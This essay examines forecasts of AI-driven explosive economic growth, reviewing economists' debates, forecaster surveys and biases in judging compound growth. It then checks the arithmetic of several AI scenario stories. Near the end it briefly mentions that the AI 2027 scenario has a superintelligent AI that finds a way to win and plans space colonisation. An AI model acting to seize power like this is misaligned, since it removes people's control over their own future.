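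At 30 percent a year, a 50 percent rise takes about a year and a half and a fourfold rise takes more than five years, so this setting largely determines whether AI services alone could support a boom. In the kitchen formula from earlier, Davidson's fourfold rise requires a ρ of −0.5 and Jones's 50 percent rise requires about −1.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of ρ for labour and capital in the American economy that run from −0.14 to −1.2, which favours Davidson, but nobody has measured the value for AI and people.

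Some bottlenecks are easier to see in a scene than in an equation. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but Jones noted that adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse. Getting there much faster would take a new kind of vehicle. If an AI physicist needed a bigger Large Hadron Collider to test a theory, it would have to wait for somebody to build one.

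In Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Jones agreed that robots equal to people in body and mind could produce "really rapid growth". Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether such robots will exist and how soon. In the same article, Ege Erdil replied to the travel example that flights can become far more comfortable even if planes can't go much faster. This is true, but comfort would have to improve a lot to make a flight worth 14 times as much.

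### A century of steady growth

In *The Great Inflection?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2023, the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, debated whether AI would cause explosive economic growth. They assumed AI that could do most or all of what people do, and defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of such growth at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

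Clancy's main evidence was that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for more than a century. Electricity, modern chemistry and computers all arrived in that time, but any of them would be hard to find on a chart of growth. Besiroglu answered that none of these could fully replace a worker, so the limit in Davidson's laptop example remained.

Clancy then asked why automation should suddenly accelerate growth when people have long been handing tasks to machines. Dockworkers once unloaded ships by hand, and human "computers" did calculations. In Clancy's sketch of research, machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, which frees people to work on the rest. But each remaining task takes 1 percent more work than the year before, because discoveries get harder. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2 percent. Growth can explode only if automation speeds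 up a great deal or reaches every task.

A small calculation shows how past steadiness could fit either side's view. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks every year and can do them in unlimited quantity, while displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. With a ρ of −1, the value Korinek and colleagues use, and f for the share of tasks left to people, output is proportional to

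1 / f²

| Year | Share of tasks left at the start | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2% |
| 51 | 50% | 4% |
| 81 | 20% | 11% |
| 91 | 10% | 23% |
| 96 | 5% | 56% |

An economist in year 40 could truthfully report that decades of automation had never caused explosive growth. That growth comes at the end, as the last bottlenecks disappear. But if people keep doing the last tenth of the tasks, growth never reaches 30 percent.

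Clancy expected something like that tenth to remain, because of what he called "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow. Plumbers need licences, and some people will always want to see a concert in person. A robot apprentice may learn a trade no faster than a human if the only way to collect the data is to do the job. Some work also adds nothing overall, such as when rival advertisers use AI to cancel out each other's campaigns. Clancy didn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but he thought that together they probably would.

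Besiroglu replied that a rich economy could pay to get around many delays. Engineers could launch a hundred different rocket designs at once instead of launching one, watching it blow up and trying again a year later. Clancy found such replies speculative, and also distrusted economic models of conditions that nobody has ever observed. He connected this with his doubts about AI, arguing that if careful reasoning can't reliably predict a world so different from ours, having much more of it may change less than people expect. If it could, intelligence would be very powerful and AI might well transform the economy.

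In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to these bottlenecks, which economists also call "weak links". Coey gives the example of a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which a growth explosion might not become visible until after 2100.

### The objections that Erdil and Besiroglu review

Erdil and Besiroglu go through nine objections to explosive growth. They rate five, including regulation and scarce inputs such as land, as "unlikely" to prevent it, and the other four as "very unlikely". They find one objection more compelling than most, which is that automation will be slow. If output rises 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth averages only 12 percent a year. General-purpose robots are the most plausible cause of such a delay, since they may need far more data and computing power than office software does.

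Erdil and Besiroglu still think this is probably wrong. The widest plausible gap they know of between AI that noticeably affects the economy and AI that can do everything is a ten-billion-fold increase in training compute. They expect better chips, better software and more spending to close even that gap within 30 to 40 years. If output rises 10,000-fold over 35 years, growth averages almost exactly 30 percent a year, so their slowest case is borderline explosive by that measure. Their stronger reply is that even if automation takes longer than 40 years, most of the growth comes near the end, as in the table.

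On regulation, they point to Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s. The example shows how hard it is to stop a valuable technology from spreading abroad, but it is less relevant to restricting technology at home, where a regulator only has to refuse a permit.

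Nine objections can add up to serious doubt even if each is unlikely to be right. Suppose, for illustration, that the five "unlikely" ones each have a 10 percent chance of preventing explosive growth and the other four each have a 3 percent chance. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 48 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the objections aren't independent. If AI is good at getting around one bottleneck, it is probably good at getting around others, which makes it less likely that at least one will hold. Given AI that can do nearly everything, they consider odds of explosive growth below 20 percent unreasonable, and Clancy's range is just below that.

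### What forecasters expect

Stories about explosive growth are far from what most informed people expect, according to the largest survey on the subject. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) questioned 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent prediction records, and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. It asked about growth in the United States, not the world.

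Respondents forecast growth twice, first based on their own beliefs about AI and then assuming a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can help in any home or factory. The table gives each group's median forecast of average yearly growth over the five years leading up to each date.

| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, rapid AI progress |
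|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even the highest figure is less than a fifth of the explosive rate. On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 (14 percent to rapid), so they weren't assuming that AI would stall. Karger and colleagues find that the experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

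*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, gives some of the economists' reasons. Many pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Others thought GDP might suffer if many people stopped working.

The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. For 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, the economists' typical range was 1 to 7 percent growth, and some AI experts went above 10 percent. About 3 percent of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues invited finished the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference. A bigger limitation is that the rapid scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and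 leaves some tasks to humans. The 3.5 percent figure is therefore not a forecast for the fully automated economy in which Binder's factories multiply.

The economists' median forecasts imply an American economy of $43.7 trillion in 2050. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic has argued the economy could reach that size twenty years earlier under "singularity-like conditions". The same article cites a newer finding from the Forecasting Research Institute that about 80 percent of each group it asked thought life at the end of 2030 would be broadly similar to life in 2026.

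More argument doesn't seem to persuade doubters. In a 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The superforecasters' median began at 5 percent and the experts' at 25. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that after the groups read each other's reasons, with prizes for understanding the other side, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent and the experts' stayed at 25. In a later project, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on their opponents' arguments, and their views didn't converge either.

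The article by the sceptic from the 2023 debate suggests that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people sensibly stay close to their original views. Jones and Tonetti's model, for instance, gives either ordinary growth or growth heading towards infinity, depending on the assumptions. If months of argument don't change the minds of people who are paid to listen, a short story is unlikely to. Its writer can more realistically hope that a sceptical reader will grant the assumption and judge what follows from it.

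### Picturing exponential growth

Readers may find these worlds hard to believe partly because people are bad at imagining compound growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five successive years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, often two thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them first didn't improve their estimates.

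Later studies found the same bias in other settings. Wagenaar and Han Timmers reported in 1978 that giving people more data points didn't improve their predictions. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff (2016) paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers about compound interest. They estimated that about a third ignored compounding entirely, and found that people with a stronger bias had saved less.

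Someone who ignores compounding would expect ten years of 30 percent growth to add 300 percent, making the economy four times as large. It would actually be about 14 times as large. At 3 percent growth, the same mistake gives an economy 1.30 times as large instead of 1.34, so people rarely notice it in ordinary life. A reader who expects a fourfold increase might find the wealth in an accurate story about the tenth year absurd.

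Wording can make fast growth easier to grasp. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele (2020) asked people about a disease with just under 1,000 cases, spreading at either 26 or 9 percent a day. After 30 days the faster rate leads to about a million cases and the slower one to about 13,000, but most people drastically underestimated the difference. They did better when given the doubling time instead of the daily percentage. A character who remarks that the economy has doubled since her son started school may therefore convey more than one who quotes the growth rate.

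None of these experiments shows why people disbelieve fiction. The participants had to extend a series of numbers themselves, whereas a novelist describes the result. The bias is also smaller for slower growth, and the pollution index grew by about 170 percent a year. As far as I know, nobody has tested whether people with a stronger bias find stories about explosive growth less believable.

The bias could even make readers too trusting. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think people accept forecasts of fast growth because a percentage sounds modest. They suggest asking first how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich seems like a lot but takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and growth of 30 percent would make people 51 times as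 rich.

The bias also can't explain the experts' doubts. Benjamin Jones found 30 percent growth implausible after compounding it. Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish on AI" and say that standard growth theory permits growth at any speed, but they have bet that American GDP per person won't grow by 15 percent in any year through 2033.

### Detail and probability

A story needs details, and adding details can make an event seem more likely even though it means more things have to happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14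 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future with both events is also a future with a suspension. In general, P(A and B) can never exceed P(A). Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of rating the combination as more likely. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, so the longer story felt more likely even though more had to happen for it to come true.

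The same thing could happen with a story about growth. "The economy grows 30 percent a year in the 2030s" gives the reader nothing to picture. A writer can add a motive, such as a race between China and America to build robots, and a method, such as carmakers converting their plants. Each addition may make the boom easier to believe in, but it can only lower the chance that the whole story comes true.

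A story can give readers good reason to think the boom itself more likely. Someone who had assumed that nobody could build robots quickly, for example, may learn from it that car plants can be converted to make them. It is a mistake, though, to think the whole story more likely than the boom alone. Readers can check for this mistake by imagining 100 futures in which the economy grows this fast and asking how many also include the race and the converted plants. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made far fewer such errors when asked "how many people out of 100" than when asked for a percentage.

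Details can also make people's estimates more accurate or less. In a 1994 study, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that someone's death was from natural causes. The average answer was 58 percent. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73 percent, closer to the true figure of 92. But listing accidents, murder and other unnatural causes raised the total for those from 32 to 53 percent, further from the true figure of 8. A vivid story about a boom might likewise make readers consider a possibility they had neglected, or make them overestimate its chances.

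A well-told sequence of events can make an outcome look more likely than it is, and a sceptic's long list of requirements can have the opposite effect. Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth, including fast automation throughout the economy, AI that automates research, enough buyers and investment, and no hugely destructive cyberattacks. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17 percent. But AI that can automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere, so the chance of all five would be higher.

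The best case for concrete scenarios is that they can be useful even if they are unlikely. Lifland values them for the specific hypotheses they produce. They can also reveal obstacles, which Clancy said are hard to see "unless you are in the weeds". For example, a writer who describes a robot on a roof waiting for an inspector has to decide whether the law still requires an inspection.

### Sounding like science fiction

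Some readers reject these worlds because they sound like science fiction. That impression depends on what people are used to and what they have read, and it would have been a poor guide in the past. In October 1903 the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might be one million to ten million years away, and the Wright brothers flew that December.

A forecast's strangeness is still some evidence against it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 old forecasts came true, and that 60 of those 100 and 720 of the 900 failures had sounded like science fiction. Then about 8 percent of the forecasts that sounded like science fiction came true, compared with 10 percent of all the forecasts. With these invented numbers, strangeness would justify slightly more doubt but nothing close to dismissal.

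Forecasts that sound like science fiction sometimes come true. Enthusiasts often cite smartphones and moon landings as examples, but they leave out the forecasts that failed. Between 1968 and 1971, Pan American World Airways put more than 90,000 people on a waiting list for flights to the Moon, but it went bankrupt in 1991 without having sent any of them.

The reply has another weakness when applied to growth. In 2022 an AI researcher predicted that American growth could rise above 20 percent within ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) answered that electricity, consumer goods and fast travel completely changed the world for people who lived through the fifty years after 1870, yet growth in those years was not extraordinary. If economies have repeatedly produced things that once sounded like science fiction while growing 2 or 3 percent a year,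 the arrival of more such things is not evidence that growth will reach 30 percent, and a story full of them may still describe an economy growing at the ordinary rate.

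## Whether stories keep to their growth assumptions

Fidelity is agreement between what a story shows and the growth rate, timing, composition and conditions it assumes. A story with a stated growth rate of 30 percent a year may show hardly any growth. A story can also be full of marvels and still describe an economy growing at 3 percent. Readers can catch both mismatches with simple arithmetic. Fidelity is separate from accuracy, since the boom in a faithful story may never come and a careless story may predict the future correctly by luck.

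Five tests cover most of what can go wrong.

| Test | Question to ask | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Does the growth compound correctly? | After ten years at 30 percent, the economy is four times as large (it should be 14) |
| Order | Does each event come after the things it needs? | A robot plant opens in March, and the power station that runs it opens in June |
| Mix | Do the goods fit the growth rate? | Robots multiply tenfold while the supply of metal stays the same |
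| Conditions | Does the story stay within what its model assumes? | The model has no robots, and robots build the hospital |
| Measure | Does the story track the same quantity throughout? | The first chapter gives GDP and the last gives share prices |

Some errors matter much less in a fast economy than in a slow one. If output doubles every year, a figure that is wrong by a factor of two puts the story a year early or late. At 3 percent growth, the same error puts it off by 23 years. It therefore helps to work out how many doublings a mismatch represents and how long those doublings would take.

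The calculations below are not the writers' own. They use figures from the stories, plus a few round assumptions where a story gives none.

### *AI 2027* and the ocean

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that economic growth in their story speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Anyone starting from today's 3 percent would probably calculate

3% × 10^1.5 = 3% × 31.6 ≈ 95% a year

which doubles an economy in just over a year. In a footnote, however, Kokotajlo and colleagues apply the speed-up to the doubling time, which gives 20 years / 31.6, or about 7.6 months (199 percent a year). The two methods give similar answers when growth is slow but not when it compounds quickly within the year. After five years, the first economy would be 28 times its original size and the second 240 times.

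Both versions fit the race ending, where the special economic zones double in a year or less, so the growth rate passes the arithmetic test. Problems arise when that rate has to produce a specific number of machines by a specific date.

At the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and "large parts of the ocean", and has nowhere left to go except the places where people live. Taking "early 2030" to mean the end of March leaves 15 months. If monthly production starts at P and doubles every d months, the total number of robots made by month t is

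total = P × (d / ln 2) × 2^(t/d)

With P at 1 million, d at 12 and t at 15, the total is 41 million. This total is generous because the formula assumes that production had already been doubling at the same pace for years before 2029. That assumption adds 17 million robots from a period when the zones hardly existed.

The ocean covers about 361 million square kilometres. "Large parts" could mean almost anything, so the table uses a tenth of it.

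| Production doubles every | Robots made by the end of March 2030 | Ocean per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 41 million | 88 hectares |
| 7.6 months | 43 million | 84 hectares |
| 3 months | 139 million | 26 hectares |
| 1 month | 47 billion | 0.08 hectares |

At either of the story's own growth rates, the robots would be about a kilometre apart. Nobody would call that full.

Suppose each robot takes up 1,000 square metres, including its share of the factories, roads and power supply. Then 41 million robots would cover an area the size of Switzerland. Covering a tenth of the ocean would take 36 billion robots, and production would have to double about once a month.

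That answer changes little under other assumptions. If each robot took up a hectare instead of 1,000 square metres, production would still have to double every six weeks. The same is true if each robot takes up 1,000 square metres but they fill only 1 percent of the ocean.

The scene comes nearly ten doublings too early. If the robots kept doubling every 7.6 months, they would fill a tenth of the ocean in 2036. If they doubled once a year, they would do so around the beginning of 2040.

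### Can the crowded ocean be defended?

Doubling times might fall as the robots got better at building robots. Suppose the zones start with 10 million robots, the first doubling takes five months, and each later doubling takes two thirds as long as the one before. Twelve doublings then fit into 15 months, enough to produce about 40 billion robots. A first doubling of five months is only a little faster than the rate in the footnote, so the defence is better than it first looks.

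But the twelfth doubling would take less than two days. Even the average doubling would take five or six weeks, a speed-up of 2.3 orders of magnitude by the footnote's method, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues give 1.5. They also point out that trade helps the zones most at the start, when there is a large ordinary economy to buy from and strip for parts. Later the zones need more than people can supply, so trade speeds growth less when the defence requires growth to be fastest.

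The sidebar's artificial alga could fill an ocean within the two months that Kokotajlo and colleagues allow. Starting from one cell a hundredth of a millimetre across, it would need about 82 doublings to cover the surface, which would take 41 days at two doublings a day. But by their own estimate, an economy based on this alga would grow about four orders of magnitude faster than today's. They offer it as something that might eventually be possible, and it can't explain an ocean that fills up while growth is 1.5 orders of magnitude faster than today's.

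Factories don't plausibly account for the space either. The story's zones are crowded with factories as well as robots, and many of the robots are themselves fixed machines, but 41 million robots would fill a tenth of the ocean only if each came with 88 hectares of factory. That is about twice the floor area of the Shanghai car plant that Kokotajlo and colleagues use in their doubling-time estimate, which has about 42 hectares.

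Solar panels are a better candidate, because they need a lot of space and little else. If panels at sea yielded as much per square metre as Binder estimates for land, covering a tenth of the ocean would supply about 80 times as much energy as the world uses now. The zones' energy supply would then have had to double more than six times in 15 months, even if it had equalled the entire world's at the start of 2029.

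None of this justifies the sentence as written, unless "large parts" means thinly scattered ships and seabed mines. The plot doesn't need the claim anyway. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that the AI cares far more about reliability than speed, because it would lose almost nothing by starting to colonise space a few years late. It could therefore wait until 2036 for the ocean to fill.

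The beginning of the boom is more consistent. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain sets out in February 2028 to convert a tenth of American car plants, and it projects a million robots a month by the middle of the year. That is ten times the 100,000 cars a month those plants were making, but the cars weighed about two tons each, and the same 200,000 tons of machinery would make a million robots of 200 kilograms. Weight is a rough guide because robots have many more fiddly joints than cars do, but it accounts for most of what looks like a tenfold error.

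The story does less well on the measure test. It switches from robots per month to the size of the zones, then to GDP, share prices and occupied ocean. In the sidebar, "economic growth" could refer to the zones or the world, and readers can't work out the world's growth rate from that of the zones.

### *Android Dreams* and the missing growth rate

In *Android Dreams*, robots produce half of world GDP by 2045. If the output people produce grows at 3 percent a year, this requires total growth of only about 6.6 percent a year on average. If people's output stayed flat, the average would be 3.5 percent. If robots took over so much work that people's output halved, the economy in 2045 would be the same size as in 2025. Growth could also average 30 percent, but then people would have to produce 95 times as much in 2045 as in 2025, with robots producing an equal amount, and any writer who assumed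 such a rise in people's output would mention it.

Growth can be low on average over a period and still be explosive by the end. If robots produced a thousandth as much as people in 2030, and their output then grew at a constant rate to match people's in 2045, that rate would be 63 percent a year. World growth would be under 7 percent as late as 2040, reach 26 percent in 2045 and pass 30 percent in 2046, so the explosion would begin just after robots matched people's output.

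*Android Dreams* therefore doesn't fail the arithmetic test, because a share of output doesn't imply any particular growth rate. A writer who used the milestone in a story about explosive growth would have to add a second figure, such as total output in 2045 or the robots' share in 2040. On the path above, robots would produce about 9 percent of world output in 2040. If their share were already 40 percent by then, growth from 2040 to 2045 would be much slower.

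### Four and a half trillion workers

L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future* has the most detailed growth figures of the three. It counts robots by the number of human workers they could replace. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the author's totals.

| Year | Robot labour, in human workers | Increase on the year before | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 1 billion | – | – |
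| 2036 | 3 billion | 3 times | 7.6 months |
| 2037 | 15 billion | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| 2038 | 90 billion | 6 times | 4.6 months |
| 2039 | 600 billion | 6.7 times | 4.4 months |
| 2040 | 4.5 trillion | 7.5 times | 4.1 months |

The sequence is smooth and the early years fit it. Manufacturers ship robots equal to 80 million workers in 2033, 240 million in 2034 and 1.1 billion in 2035, for a total of 1.4 billion. That is somewhat more than the 1 billion in the table, but the difference is only half a doubling, which hardly matters here, and the author may have meant the middle of the year.

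The growth of Martian industry is also consistent. In the late 2030s, robot factories on Mars are on course to cover the planet by 2055. Mars has a surface of about 145 million square kilometres, so covering it from a single square kilometre takes 27 doublings. If the doublings start in 2037, each takes eight months. That is half as fast as on Earth in 2040, which seems reasonable for a cold planet with weaker sunlight.

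Finding room for the robots on Earth is harder. Each humanoid in the story does the work of two people, so doing the work of 4.5 trillion people would take 2.25 trillion humanoids. Most human societies survive, and machines have places such as the Sahara, the Australian outback, Antarctica and Xinjiang to themselves. Those four cover very roughly 30 million square kilometres, which leaves each robot about 13 square metres, the size of a small bedroom. If each used 500 watts on average, they would need about 60 times as much energy as people use today, before counting any mines or foundries.

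The author partly anticipates this by noting that the count makes less sense over time because the robots do different kinds of work. If a typical machine in 2040 did as much as 200 people, there would be about 22 billion machines with 1,300 square metres each, which is much easier to believe. "4.5 trillion workers" therefore measures how much work the machines can do, and shouldn't appear in a scene as 4.5 trillion bodies.

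The story switches from GDP to manufacturing output when growth becomes extraordinary. It gives American GDP growth of 5 percent a year for 2031–32. For 2040 it gives world manufacturing output, at more than a thousand times the 2025 level, but no GDP figure. If manufacturing is about a sixth of the world economy, a thousandfold rise at 2025 prices would by itself make world GDP about 170 times as large. If the economy grew 5 percent a year until 2035, it would then have to multiply by 2.5 every year until 2040. Measured at 2040 prices, the total increase in GDP might be a small fraction of the 170-fold figure. Readers can tell that growth has become explosive, but not what GDP growth rate official statistics would show.

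### Robots in a scenario without robotics

Suppose a novel is set in 2029 in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, with American growth on its way to 15 percent. In the first chapter, robots in Ohio finish building a factory that will make more robots. The date and growth rate match the scenario, but it includes no rapid advance in robotics.

Adding the robots would change most of the scenario's other numbers. The large pay rise outside cognitive work depends on physical workers being scarce, and robots would compete with them. Office workers who lose their jobs look for new ones mainly in those physical occupations, so they would find fewer openings, and unemployment among them would probably rise above 18 percent. Growth would probably be faster as well. Korinek and colleagues find that AI does little to speed up discovery by 2030, partly because research still depends on physical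 tasks, and robots could take over some of those too.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the model, describes a nurse who can leave charting and supply orders to AI but still has to bathe her patients herself. If a robot bathed even one of them, the story would no longer fit the model.

A story can also break its model's conditions even if it has no robots. Korinek and colleagues leave out the feedback in which layoffs reduce spending and cause more layoffs, so their unemployment figures don't support a slump like the one in the Citrini memo. Their model also assumes that displaced workers earn the full wage of their new occupation as soon as they find a job. A story about an accountant who retrains as an electrician and spends two years on an apprentice's pay is more realistic than the model, but the model doesn't predict her income.

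Even the public guide exaggerates the scenario a little. Anthropic writes that growth of 15 percent would double the economy every 4.5 years. At 15 percent compounded once a year, doubling takes almost exactly five years. The shorter figure is right for the model's unrounded rate of 15.4 percent, which is in logarithms (0.693 / 0.154 = 4.5). The word "every" is a more serious problem, because most of the growth is a one-off gain and the model ends in 2030, before the economy has doubled once. Doubling times are a natural way to explain a growth rate, but a novelist could easily take this one to mean that the growth continues through the 2030s.

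### Whether to follow a model its makers distrust

A story can pass all five tests and still rest on a model that the model's own makers don't believe. Potlogea and Ho think GATE's 23 percent growth in 2027 is far too aggressive. Some economists who reviewed the Anthropic Institute's model told Anthropic that the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while other reviewers thought the modest scenario understated what AI was already doing. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their forecast up to 2026 as much better grounded than what follows. They consider it plausible that AI would improve up to five times faster or slower in 2027 than it does in their story, and the story's whole industrial boom comes after that.

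A writer who distrusts a model may still have reason to follow it, because its numbers depend on one another. GATE's early growth, for example, depends on an enormous investment boom. If a writer finds 23 percent growth absurd and cuts it to 10 but keeps the boom, the story no longer follows GATE or any other model. A writer can also doubt one number and still trust other parts of the model. Epoch AI still has some trust in GATE's general pattern.

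A faithful story can also show what is wrong with the model. A figure like $25 trillion is hard to react to, but a story set in GATE's version of 2025 would have had to show a quarter of everything the world produced going into AI, with governments and firms cancelling other projects to pay for it. Readers would have seen at once why nobody expected this to happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues make a related case for being specific even about things they can't know. They argue that the project would have lost much of its value if they had simply asserted that a superintelligent AI would find some way to win, and that working out the details gave them a better sense of the situation.

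The main objection is that such stories can mislead readers. Modellers put their doubts in caveats, which writers rarely keep when they turn a result into a scene. Readers of a story about a family in an economy growing at 23 percent will remember the family and forget that the modellers rejected the figure. Tversky and Kahneman's work with forecasters also showed that a plausible sequence of causes can make an event seem more likely than it should. GATE also leaves out so much that even a story faithful to it would be mostly invention, presented under the model's name.

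I think there is good reason for a story to keep strictly to its model's growth assumptions when it is meant to show what the model implies, but little reason when it is meant to show what might happen. A forecast that keeps a growth rate neither the writer nor the modeller believes misleads people, however carefully the writer compounds it.

Departing openly from the model is then better, most clearly in two situations. The first is when events have already contradicted the model. The investment boom in GATE's default run never started, so a story that uses that run should move the whole sequence. If the boom begins in 2030, the surge in growth comes in 2032, and moving only the surge would break the order. The second is when the model leaves out the story's subject, as with the robots in Ohio.

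A writer who openly departs from a story's growth assumptions has to give the original figure, name the assumption that changes and follow the change through. The existing stories do this in places. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the top of *AI 2027* explaining that their median estimates for advanced AI had been somewhat later than 2027. They left the story itself unchanged, so readers can adjust the dates themselves.

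The novelist with the Ohio factory could do the same with one line of arithmetic. The rough calculation for the extreme scenario, in which AI does 30 percent of labour tasks, was 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.8, or about 14 percent. If robots take over another 10 percent of the tasks with the same gain on each, the result is 0.6 × 0.40 × 0.8, or about 19 percent. The novelist can print both figures in an afterword. Electricians' pay would also have to fall, but this calculation can't show by how much, so the novelist should say in the afterword that the pay figure is invented.
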